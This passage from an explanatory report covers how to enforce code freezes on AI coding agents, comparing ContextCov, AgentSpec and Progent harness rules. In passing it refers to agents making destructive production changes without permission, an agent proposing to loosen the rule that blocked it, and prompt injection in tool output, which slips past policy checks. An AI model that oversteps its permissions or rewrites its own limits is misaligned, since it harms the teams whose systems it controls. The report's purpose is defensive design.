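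| Result | Instruction file only | Reflection | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes that broke no rule | 201 (67.0%) | 151 (50.3%) | 265 (88.3%) |
| Tasks solved | 159 (53.0%) | 157 (52.3%) | 172 (57.3%) |
| Average time spent on feedback | None | 133.7 seconds | 27.7 seconds |
| Average total time | 327.9 seconds | 461.4 seconds | 422.4 seconds |

The way compliance was measured favours ContextCov, because its own checks determined whether a change broke a rule. Its agent could keep correcting the code until those checks passed, while the agent with only the file never saw their results. The checks were also imperfect. People agreed with about 83% of the 384 violations they examined from those ContextCov had reported in the projects' existing code.

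The reflection figure of 50.3% is even less certain. Sharma reports the same results for the reflection runs under two supposedly different scoring methods, with 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations. The figure may therefore come from the reflection model's own verdicts rather than from ContextCov's checks.

The project's tests independently measured whether the agent solved each task. The agent solved 13 more tasks with ContextCov than with the file alone, a difference that would be fairly unusual if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.031). But Sharma made three such comparisons without adjusting for the number, and the result would not pass a standard adjustment. The safer conclusion is that the checks didn't make the agent worse at solving problems.

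ContextCov added about 95 seconds, or 29%, to the average task compared with the file alone. It sent about a third as much text to language models for feedback as reflection did. The paper's abstract gives a 3.4-fold saving, which appears to be per solved task. Neither figure includes the resources used to write the checks.

With ContextCov, the agent still broke only rules about the appearance of code. According to the same checks, it broke none about commands. This is encouraging for a freeze, which is mostly a rule about commands, but Sharma did not test any rule with a date.

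A rule such as "do not run the deployment command from 20 December to 2 January" should be easy to express, since a Python check can read the clock. "Make no changes to production" is much harder, because the check would have to identify which address belongs to production and which commands change it. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so it might block every database command, including reads.

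If a freeze exempts changes that the incident manager approves, the check would need to be able to read a record of the approval. Lemkin's rule against changes without permission would need a similar record. A freeze that the user declares only in chat would not be in the instruction file.

Sharma suggests that an agent blocked by a rule it considers too broad could propose a better version. This is sensible for a code style rule, but during a freeze a person outside the session should approve any such edit, because the agent would be proposing to loosen the rule that stopped it.

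### Languages for writing agent policies

Researchers have also designed small languages for stating what an agent may do. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition, and an action for the harness to take. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction above a set amount, the harness asks the user to confirm it. The researchers built versions for agents that run code, control robots, or drive cars. A freeze fits this form well. The event is a database command, the condition is that the date falls within the freeze and the target is production, and the action is to stop.

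*Progent* (2025) takes a similar approach but focuses on the details of each tool call. Its policies use a format based on JSON Schema, a standard way to describe which values data may contain. A rule can allow or forbid a tool depending on the values the agent supplies, and can specify what happens instead when the harness blocks a call.

Suppose the agent changes databases only through a tool that requires it to name the environment. A Progent rule could forbid the tool when the environment is "production", without interpreting shell text. This works only if the tool connects to the environment that the agent names. JSON Schema cannot refer to the current time, so the team would probably have to load the rule when the freeze starts and remove it when the freeze ends.

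A developer can add Progent by wrapping each tool in a check, or by routing the agent's model requests through a separate program. A language model can also write the policy for each task, permitting only the tools and values that the task seems to need. After a tool returns a result, a model judges whether the policy needs to change and, if it does, writes the new policy in response to a separate prompt.

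Automatic policy updates are convenient for ordinary work but risky during a freeze. If a model can loosen the policy because the task seems to require it, the freeze again depends on a model's judgement. The team should keep freeze rules out of the part of the policy that the model can rewrite.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the defence against hostile text in a tool's output still depends on the model recognising the attack, although an attacker would have to mislead the model at both prompts. It also notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, even though Progent includes tools that look for errors and overlapping conditions.

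### Commands and agents that the rules miss

A list of forbidden commands blocks only those its author thought of, and it probably would not have included the misleading command in the Supabase deletion. A list of permitted commands is safer because the harness blocks anything not on the list. But it interrupts more legitimate work, and its author could still have permitted the misleading command by mistake.

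A check that examines the command more closely can still misjudge its effect, which may depend on a setting stored elsewhere, such as the database address, or on a script that the command starts. For a freeze, blocking access to production is therefore more reliable than predicting which commands will change it. The harness can do this with a network sandbox, and the database can do it with a read-only role.

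The harness may also have faults, as Cursor's and Replit's planning modes did. A team can test its rules before the freeze by asking the agent to make a harmless change to a copy of the database and confirming that the harness blocks it. The team should repeat the test after updating the software, because vendors change these controls often. Anthropic's documentation, for example, lists many differences between recent versions of Claude Code.

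Even a perfect harness controls only the agents that run inside it, so a company that uses both Claude Code and Codex would have to write its freeze twice, in different formats, and keep the dates the same in both.
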